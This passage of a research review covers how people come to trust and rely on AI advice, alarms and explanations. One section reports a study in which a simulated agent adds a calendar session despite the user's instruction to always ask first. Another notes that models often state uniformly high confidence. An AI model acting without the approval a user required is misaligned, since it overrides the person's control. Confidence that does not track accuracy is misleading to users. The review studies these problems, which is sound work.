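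One group saw the AI's recommended weights, and another saw the weights with an explanation. The third saw a "knowledge nudge", which described what matters for the task without giving any weights. In terms of the four stages, the nudge helps with analysis, while the recommendation helps with the decision. The share of people who relied on the AI was:

| Task | Recommendation | Explanation | Nudge |
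|---|---|---|---|
| Money game | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Puzzles | 27% | 33% | 44% |

(The published table has 32.33% for nudges in the money game. That is 43 people divided by 133, but the group had 129.)

The differences were statistically significant only for the puzzles. People also rated the AI more intelligent when it gave an explanation (5.61 out of 7) or a nudge (5.84) than when it gave only a recommendation (5.19). Those who rated it more intelligent relied on it more. Participants' sense of autonomy was about the same in all three groups.

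The result for nudges may come from the way the team measured reliance. With a recommendation or explanation, people counted as relying on the AI if their final weights were almost proportional to the recommended ones (a cosine similarity above 0.978). With a nudge, they counted if they put the most important trait first and matched the AI's ranking on at least three traits. Suppose the AI recommends 50 points for competence, 30 for trustworthiness and 10 for each of the others, and someone settles on 70, 20, 5 and 5. That person would count as relying on the AI under the rule for nudges, because the rankings match perfectly, but not under the rule for recommendations, because the cosine similarity is only 0.957.

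The fair comparison is between the recommendation and the explanation, because both used the same rule. They differed by 2 points in the money game and 6 in the puzzles. With about 130 people in each group, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

The experiment provides even less evidence about trust. It included a trust questionnaire, but the scores correlated so closely with perceived intelligence (0.92 and 0.94) that the researchers left the questionnaire out of the main analysis. Because all three kinds of help pointed people towards the trait that mattered for the task, the study also can't show which kind leads people to follow bad advice.

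### How much of the answer to give

Systems that help with the same stage can also differ in how much help they give. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving people more of an answer leaves them less able to work alone. The 132 participants solved logic puzzles, using clues to work out the order of six objects. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, and then alone again for about 8 minutes.

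In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI. Another 47 could ask an AI to reveal the position of one object, and 43 could ask for the positions of three. Both groups could ask once per puzzle, and asking slightly lowered their score. The AI was always right, although participants did not know this, so differences in its accuracy could not explain the results.

Giving more of the answer did not do more harm on average. People who could get three positions did somewhat better while they had the AI (p < 0.10), and afterwards performed about as well as those who had never had it. Those who could get only one position did no better with the AI and somewhat worse afterwards (p = 0.08). Both differences are uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes it only repeated information they already had from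 a clue.

The averages hide a difference between stronger and weaker solvers. The team grouped participants by their performance in the first phase and measured how many objects they placed correctly per minute in the last phase.

| Condition | Stronger solvers | Weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.82 | 3.36 |
| AI reveals three positions | 5.19 | 2.63 |

Weaker solvers used the more informative AI on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger solvers, and spent less of their time working alone. This may have stopped them from learning, but it is only a correlation.

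The same problem affects the comparison between heavy and light users. Wu and colleagues matched 24 people who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles with people who never asked but had performed similarly at the start. In the last phase, the heavy users took longer per puzzle than their matches (116 seconds vs. 78) and placed fewer objects correctly (4.15 vs. 4.99). Light users did about as well as their matches. But matching on early performance cannot rule out that people who were losing interest, or who found the later puzzles especially hard, both asked for more help and learned less.

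If help does slow learning, it could also affect later reliance. In Gao and Lee's model, people prefer automation when they trust it more than themselves, so someone who has failed to improve should want more help. But they may not realise they have failed. Among people with the more informative AI, weaker solvers agreed slightly more than stronger ones that they had "found a strategy" (4.37 versus 4.04). Wu and colleagues did not measure trust or offer the AI again in the last phase, so the experiment cannot show whether heavy users would have kept relying on it.

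### Suggesting, asking and acting

AI agents can now book appointments, place orders and send messages, and some do so before the user asks. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest an action for the user to review, or take the action without further confirmation.

In one study, 30 students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used AI agents, read records of four agents helping someone over a simulated week. In one record, a person taking a language class tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent asks and waits for approval. On Day 4 it adds a session without asking, then reports what it did. The session fits the person's schedule and the details are correct. Participants imagined being the user and rated their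 trust from 1 to 5 at Days 2, 4 and 7.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went against a user preference it had previously followed, and rose by 1.27 when an agent went back to following the preference. In one sequence, the agent followed the preference, went against it once and then followed it again. Trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as very appropriate (4.71 out of 5).

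If success in the Beta model means a correct outcome, the model would capture none of this loss, because every action in these records had a correct outcome. A model for an agent that acts needs to represent whether the agent had permission.

The study doesn't show that acting is worse for trust than suggesting. Trust fell when an agent acted without approval after the user had asked to approve its actions, but it also fell when an agent kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent after it "asked the user again twice, despite being told not to seek approval."

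However, participants objected more to an unauthorised action than to an unnecessary question. They also chose between an agent that intervened at the right depth but left out a detail and one that did complete work at the wrong depth. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked, despite the missing detail. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% went to the agent that acted as instructed but left out a detail, so most people accepted an unnecessary question to get complete work.

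Timing also mattered. Participants accepted only 26.7% of offers of correct help that competed with their current task, for example by using up an AI allowance they needed for a job application. They accepted 97.8% of offers to do the work overnight, even when they would have to correct the result in the morning.

All of these judgments are about imaginary situations, and the users in the records stated their preferences explicitly, which real users often do not. The questionnaire also included a reminder of people's earlier trust rating and a question about whether the agent had checked with the user first, which may have made the violations more noticeable. In real use, someone might not notice an unrequested calendar entry, or might be glad of it.

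Current agents often choose the wrong depth. Oh and colleagues also tested nine language models with simulated users in ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days. Claude Opus 5, the best overall, matched the user's preferred depth 52.4% of the time. The most common problem was failing to act, rather than overstepping. When the simulated user wanted the agent to act, the models finished without a valid attempt in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. Newer models may do better, but an agent trained only to avoid unauthorised actions could still lose trust by asking too often.

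## Why do false alarms and missed warnings affect users differently?

An alarm helps people both when it sounds and when it is silent. A working smoke detector wakes a family if there is a fire, and on all other nights it lets them sleep without getting up to check. The first benefit depends on people responding to the alarm (compliance), and the second on their trusting its silence (reliance). False alarms and misses can damage these two habits separately.

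### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer (2001) suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in a simulated production plant. Students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator, which was more accurate for some students than for others. They partly adjusted to its accuracy, but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging, so the design of the display also affected compliance.

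Meyer developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which analyses how a rational user would respond. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm is right, known as its positive predictive value (PPV). Reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right, the negative predictive value (NPV):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{\text{silences with no danger}}{\text{all silences}}$$

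On this account, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance on silence.

### Thresholds and rare dangers

Signal detection theory explains why designers have to trade false alarms against missed warnings. A detector takes a noisy measurement, such as the amount of smoke in the air, and sounds an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Dangerous cases tend to give higher readings than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. Only a detector that separates the two ranges more clearly can reduce both errors.

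Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangers and sounds a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. If only 1 case in 100 is dangerous, most of its alarms are false. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases, and what would happen with a higher threshold, assuming the readings for safe and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 90 | 59 |
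| Dangers missed | 10 | 41 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 11 | 1.7 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 8% | 37% |

With the low threshold, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Ignoring these alarms may therefore be reasonable. The difference can be large, as in the armour task, where a missed danger risks injury and an unnecessary response only wastes time.

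Designers of safety systems usually choose a low threshold to avoid misses, an approach that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls "fail-safe". Users of the detector above would then get 99 false alarms for every miss. A false alarm interrupts them immediately, but they may never find out about some of the misses.

### Do false alarms also reduce reliance on silence?

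Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two behaviours are really separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids that sounded an alarm:

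| Aid | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

The students knew which kind of error to expect. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, because silence always meant nothing was wrong.

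False alarms reduced compliance. When the aid prone to false alarms correctly announced a failure, students took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

The false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance on silence. Students with this aid tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both behaviours, while misses damage only reliance on silence.

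That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students could be 90% sure they would have an alarm to check. They may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the alarm rather than because they doubted the silence. Dixon and colleagues thought this explanation was hard to reconcile with the slow responses, but students could have looked early and then checked again. When the aid correctly stayed silent, these students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as with the perfect aid (93%).

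An experiment with a different design gives better evidence for the double effect. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each shown with a red cue for "target" or a green cue for "no target". They learned after every answer whether they had been right, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. When the green cues were right 90% of the time, students relied on them if the red cues were right 95% of the time. If the red cues were right only 75% of the time, the green cues had no significant effect on students' willingness to answer "no target". Making the green cues less accurate did not significantly reduce compliance with the red ones, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect. One possible explanation is that people fear missing something more than responding needlessly, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on the absence of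 an alarm.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no such spillover. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system inspected the finished product. The system caught 80% of faults and gave false alarms for 40% of good containers in every group, but faults were rarer in some groups than in others, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Students rarely overrode a green light (no alarm) unless green lights were often wrong. However, the groups with the largest share of false alarms also had the most accurate green lights, because faults were rare. This accuracy could have hidden any harm that false alarms did to reliance on green lights.

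False alarms reduce compliance in all of these experiments, but it is unsettled whether they also reduce reliance on silence. Any model of trust in alarms should still keep separate records for alarms and silences. The Beta model described earlier counts all failures together, so it cannot represent someone who ignores the alarm but still relies on its silence.

### Does trust explain the effect?

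Misses can damage trust more than false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that, in earlier research, false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses did. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms and rose after 18.5%, and situations in which no alarm sounded hurt trust more. This may be partly because misses can have worse consequences. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a miss on the railway can kill someone, while a false alarm might only delay the train. A single miss could therefore damage trust more than a single false alarm, even if false alarms do more damage in total because there are so many of them.

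*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) tested whether trust links a system's errors to users' behaviour. In the study, 88 people performed a simulated flight task and responded to a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for the rest. False alarms reduced compliance with its signals but not reliance on its silence, and misses did the reverse. Trust ratings helped to explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not the effect of misses on reliance.

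Chancey and Handley argue that trust matters when people clearly have a choice to make and face some risk. An alarm forces a choice, but silence doesn't, so people may check a silent system more or less often without ever deciding whether they trust it. If so, restoring someone's trust after a missed warning might barely change how often they check.

However, Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports that in the high-risk group, false alarms were also linked to reliance on the system's silence through people's trust in how the system worked. The experiment measured trust rather than changing it directly, so something else that varied with trust could explain the link.

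### Letting people check alarms

When most alarms are false, people often stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the group in which 1 alarm in 10 was true responded to only about 16% of alarms. Individual students used very different strategies, however. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all of them.

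In the second experiment, 80 new participants could spend about 8 seconds checking an alarm against perfectly accurate data. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 1 alarm in 10 was true, participants checked most alarms and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 7 in 10 were true, they accepted more alarms without checking, so they made the right decision only 82% of the time.

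In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, people completed fewer chemical orders when they could check the alarms, an average of 61 compared with 75 when they could not. In a third experiment, each check took nearly twice as long, and most people still checked. But adding another task to their workload affected their responses, which matters for hospitals, where nurses rarely have time to spare.

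### Graded alarms

Graded alarms show people which alerts are worth checking. They use two or more thresholds, so a moderately high reading triggers a warning ("possible danger") and a very high reading triggers an alarm. With the two thresholds in the earlier table, the detector would give 158 alarms, 37% of them true, and 922 warnings, 3% of them true. It would give as many alerts as the low threshold alone, but users could treat warnings and alarms differently.

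People use this information. Another 60 participants worked in the simulated chemical plant with either ordinary or graded alarms. Among participants who couldn't check, those with graded alarms responded to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, while those with ordinary alarms responded to roughly 70% of alarms. Among participants who could check, those with ordinary alarms checked 92% of alarms, while those with graded alarms checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and mostly accepted the rest. Participants rated the graded system higher on trust, and it left them more time for the ordering task.

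Adding more warning stages may help further. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage system, more with a three-stage system, and more still with an ordinary alarm.

People may ignore the warnings. In the invented example, 31 of the 100 dangers would appear only as warnings, so a user who ignored all 922 warnings would miss those 31. Graded alarms therefore work best when people can check a warning with little effort.

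### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff who receive too many alerts can become less responsive to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system.

Clinicians who override an alert may still have paid attention to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient" as the reason. They may have intended to follow up, or they may have picked a reason only because it was the quickest way to close the window.

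Asking staff whether they feel alert fatigue can also mislead. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant reported no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on the alerts. Others said they dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Staff can therefore dismiss a correct alert that appears at the wrong moment, just as they would a false one.

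Direct observation avoids some of these problems. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) had observers record nurses' responses to bedside monitors in two Israeli intensive care units, counting even a glance as a response. Nurses then received training and permission to set the alarm thresholds, which had been the doctors' job. Afterwards, they reported more trust in the alarms and more confidence in setting them, but the response rate rose only from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit.

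*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a laminated checklist placed under each monitor in one Istanbul unit. After 15 days, response times had fallen from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority alarms and from 13 to 10 seconds for the most urgent ones. The comparison units did not improve. However, the team did not assign units at random, and many of the comparison units' figures are identical before and after, including averages given to two decimal places. That is odd for two separate days of observation, so the result needs replicating.

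Removing useless alerts addresses the cause more directly. The 2025 review describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, clinicians accepted it more readily. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) also links combined measures to fewer unnecessary alarms in intensive care. But *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026) found little direct evidence that alarm management makes patients safer.

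Another proposal is software that learns which alerts each clinician overrides and suppresses similar ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this is feasible, but the evidence comes only from single-site studies. If clinicians override alerts out of habit, the software would learn to hide warnings they should have read.

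## Do explanations and confidence statements help people rely on the right advice?

A graded alarm is a simple confidence statement. Many decision aids give more detail, such as a percentage ("90% sure") or a reason for the advice. The hope is that people will use the size of the figure or the strength of the reason to accept good advice and reject bad advice. In Lee and See's terms, this would improve the resolution of trust as well as its average level.

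### Confidence figures

An early test, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), had mixed results. In it, 72 people used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction instead. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

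Showing the AI's confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust but did not make the final answers more accurate. Participants who saw a figure switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw none switched about equally often whatever its confidence. The figures had this effect even on participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

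Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + h(1-p)}$$

This is above one half whenever $p$ is larger than $h$. For example, if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 55%, the AI is right in 55% of their disagreements. A person should therefore follow the AI's advice even when its confidence is low, unless they are more accurate on that kind of case.

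Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people had good reason to doubt its answer but no better one of their own. The confidence figure did change behaviour when it was high, but people and the AI rarely disagreed in those cases. Confidence figures should be more useful to someone who knows things the AI doesn't. Zhang and her colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the AI for some participants, but this only reduced its accuracy from 84% to 83% in testing and made no clear difference to the results.

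Some figures are also hard to interpret. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Showing a similarity score with the AI's verdict helped no more than showing the verdict alone. A similarity score of 10% is strong evidence that the faces belong to different people, but a user who mistakes it for a confidence figure will read it as "only 10% sure" and reject the AI's best advice.

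### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Zhang and colleagues also tested an explanation, a chart showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no visible effect on when people switched, but only nine people saw it, so the test could have missed a useful effect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, later ran a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Earlier studies had often used an AI that was far more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow it more would have looked like an improvement.

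On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the tasks.

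The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but, for the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. People followed explained advice more often whether or not it was good. The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could already see the AI's mistakes on that task.

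They also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy. As with Zhang and colleagues' confidence figures, people learned when to doubt the AI but not what the right answer was. Other designs show explanations only when the user's trust is low or high.

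People may like explanations even when they don't benefit from them, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between explanations. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

In a smaller experiment with similar results, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (*AI Trust*, 2023) asked 215 people to decide which mushrooms to eat in a game, with advice from an AI that was either 96% or 60% accurate in testing. Explanations raised trust only in some conditions, and the AI's performance affected trust more than its explanations did. When good performance was not guaranteed, explanations seemed to encourage over-reliance.

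### The effort of checking

One account of these results is that explanations make people trust the AI more without making them think. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefits, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task without it.

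A simple version of this says that a person should check the AI's answer when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

where $p$ is how likely they think the AI is to be right, $L$ is what they lose by accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking. (This assumes that checking always reveals the right answer.) Highlighting words in a beer review barely reduces $c$, because the person still has to read the review to know whether the highlights are representative.

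Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Explanations made no clear difference in small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares). In 50 by 50 mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, explanations reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

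The next two studies varied the explanation. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same path as the highlights, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. These directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. The easiest version to check turned the path blue after it had gone through a wall, and nobody who saw it followed the AI's wrong advice. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the version clearly reduced over-reliance.

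In the fourth study, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they over-relied on the AI less when the reward was higher. By the formula, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2 cents at the lower reward and 10 cents at the higher one. In the final study, people valued explanations more when the task was harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

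This is good evidence that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to make. It is weaker evidence that explanations will help outside the laboratory, because every wrong explanation in these mazes contained a visible error. A wrong medical explanation may contain no visible error, or one that only a doctor could spot.

The account may also explain why operators monitor automation less as they come to trust it. With a 50-cent reward, someone who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time can expect to gain only 2.5 cents by checking, so they may stop reading explanations that they read carefully at first. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this, because they withheld feedback in the main part of each study to keep trust steady.

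### Explaining how the system works

Some explanations describe how the system works rather than the evidence for a particular answer. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of this kind over 30 rounds of advice. The 609 participants ran a simulated bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing the demand. Participants in five groups made their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate and chose between the two, while a control group had no AI.

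| What people received with the advice | Rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Why the system was designed as it was | 46.5% |
| How it calculated each order, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both kinds of explanation | 35.7% |
| The AI's running profits beside their own | 48.2% |

The fullest explanation reduced use of the AI by nearly 10 percentage points. The drop was mostly under-reliance, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. If so, the explanation reduced reliance by raising self-confidence, as Gao and Lee's model would predict.

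Showing the AI's running profits raised trust. This is plausible because a single day's profit is weak evidence of whether an order was wise, while luck averages out in a running total. But the team recruited this group about four months after the others, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions. People followed the AI more often when demand varied widely than when demand was steady (48% of rounds compared with 38%), but they ended up trusting the AI less (3.8 out of 7 compared with 4.8). They may have blamed the AI for bad luck while doubting their own estimates even more.

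### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models' answers come with explanations by default, usually in fluent prose that takes effort to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had clickable sources, and each participant saw every combination.

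Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older AI. Sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers and still increased reliance on right ones, though less than explanations did.

This result fits the effort-of-checking account, because a link makes a claim easier to verify. But links help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely did. People who saw an explanation or sources were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is another way of checking an answer.

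Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally instead of adding them at random, so these three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people can spot a contradiction without knowing the answer, just as they can spot the path through the maze wall.

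### Learning what a confidence figure means

A user who sees the same system's confidence figures every day might learn that advice it marks as "90%" certain is right only 70% of the time. The studies so far mostly treat a confidence figure as something people either understand or don't, but Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this.

They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned immediately whether their judgment was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the meaning of its confidence differed between four groups:

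| Condition | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People in the overconfident condition quickly learned to reject the AI's wrong answers, accepting 62% of them in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten.

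Li and Steyvers explain this with a model from reinforcement learning, the study of how people and machines learn from the results of their choices. It works in log odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. If the AI reports confidence $c_t$ on trial $t$, the person believes it is right with probability $v_t$, where

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

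Baseline trust, $b$, raises or lowers belief in the AI at every level of reported confidence. Sensitivity to that confidence is $w$. If $w$ is 0, the person ignores the reported confidence, and if $w$ is negative, they trust the AI less when it reports more confidence.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome $g_t$ (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with what they expected, and adjusts both numbers:

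$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,(g_t - v_t) \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,(g_t - v_t)\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustments, and each can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

On average, participants started with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, so they read "50%" as about 65% and "90%" as about 89%. If the AI then reports 90% confidence and is wrong, the average learning rates from the overconfident condition reduce baseline trust to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59. The person now reads "50%" as 55% and "90%" as 82%, so a single confident mistake has made them more sceptical of every answer, including those the AI was unsure about.

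Over 50 trials with the overconfident AI, participants' baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while their sensitivity to the AI's confidence more than quadrupled. A single trust rating would show only the loss of trust. Baseline trust and sensitivity roughly correspond to Lee and See's distinction between the average level of trust and its resolution.

The model also shows an exception to the rule that failures affect trust more than successes. When the AI was overconfident, baseline trust did change faster after failures (a learning rate of 0.46, compared with 0.29 after successes). But when the AI was underconfident, baseline trust changed faster after successes (0.51, compared with 0.14 after failures). People seem to learn most from the outcomes that most clearly show how the AI's confidence is misleading.

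Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each other condition. Those who succeeded ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to trust the AI more when it was less confident. Those who failed ended at 0.01, so they had stopped believing the AI's stated confidence but had not learned that they could reverse it.

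Confidence figures from real AI systems are probably harder to learn from than those in Li and Steyvers's study, which were made extremely informative so that people could learn in one session. In the standard condition, the study's settings imply that the AI was right more than 99% of the time when it reported 70% confidence, so participants mainly had to find the threshold that separated right answers from wrong ones. With a typical AI, an answer at 70% confidence is often wrong, and a user may need hundreds of outcomes to tell 70% from 80%. Participants in the study also had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's, and they received feedback every time.

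### Confidence in words

Chatbots more often express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

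All the percentages are multiples of 4, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences may be noise, but the overall range is very large. People also seem to treat a plain answer as a fairly confident one. In the middle of the table, they relied on "I'm pretty sure" less than on a phrase with no mention of certainty.

People therefore respond to hedges, but hedges improve decisions only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with uncertainty phrases and highlighting in language models' answers, only some types improved reliance.

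*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models often hedge badly. In one 2023 study, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their reasoning was. A 2025 study found that models gave fewer explanations of probability when a situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which may be when people need them most. Newer models may hedge better than those from 2023.

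Li and Steyvers' model shows why constant confidence is worse than ordinary overconfidence. If a chatbot sounds 94% sure of everything, the term containing $w$ is the same for every answer. Feedback can lower the user's trust in the chatbot as a whole, but the chatbot's confidence can't help them pick out the wrong answers. Users can correct much more easily for an overconfident system if its stated confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy.

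### What happens without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this learning depends on feedback. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. The questions were hard enough that students in a pilot got only 47% right with two options to choose from. Some participants had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

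When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than build slowly with a good adviser.

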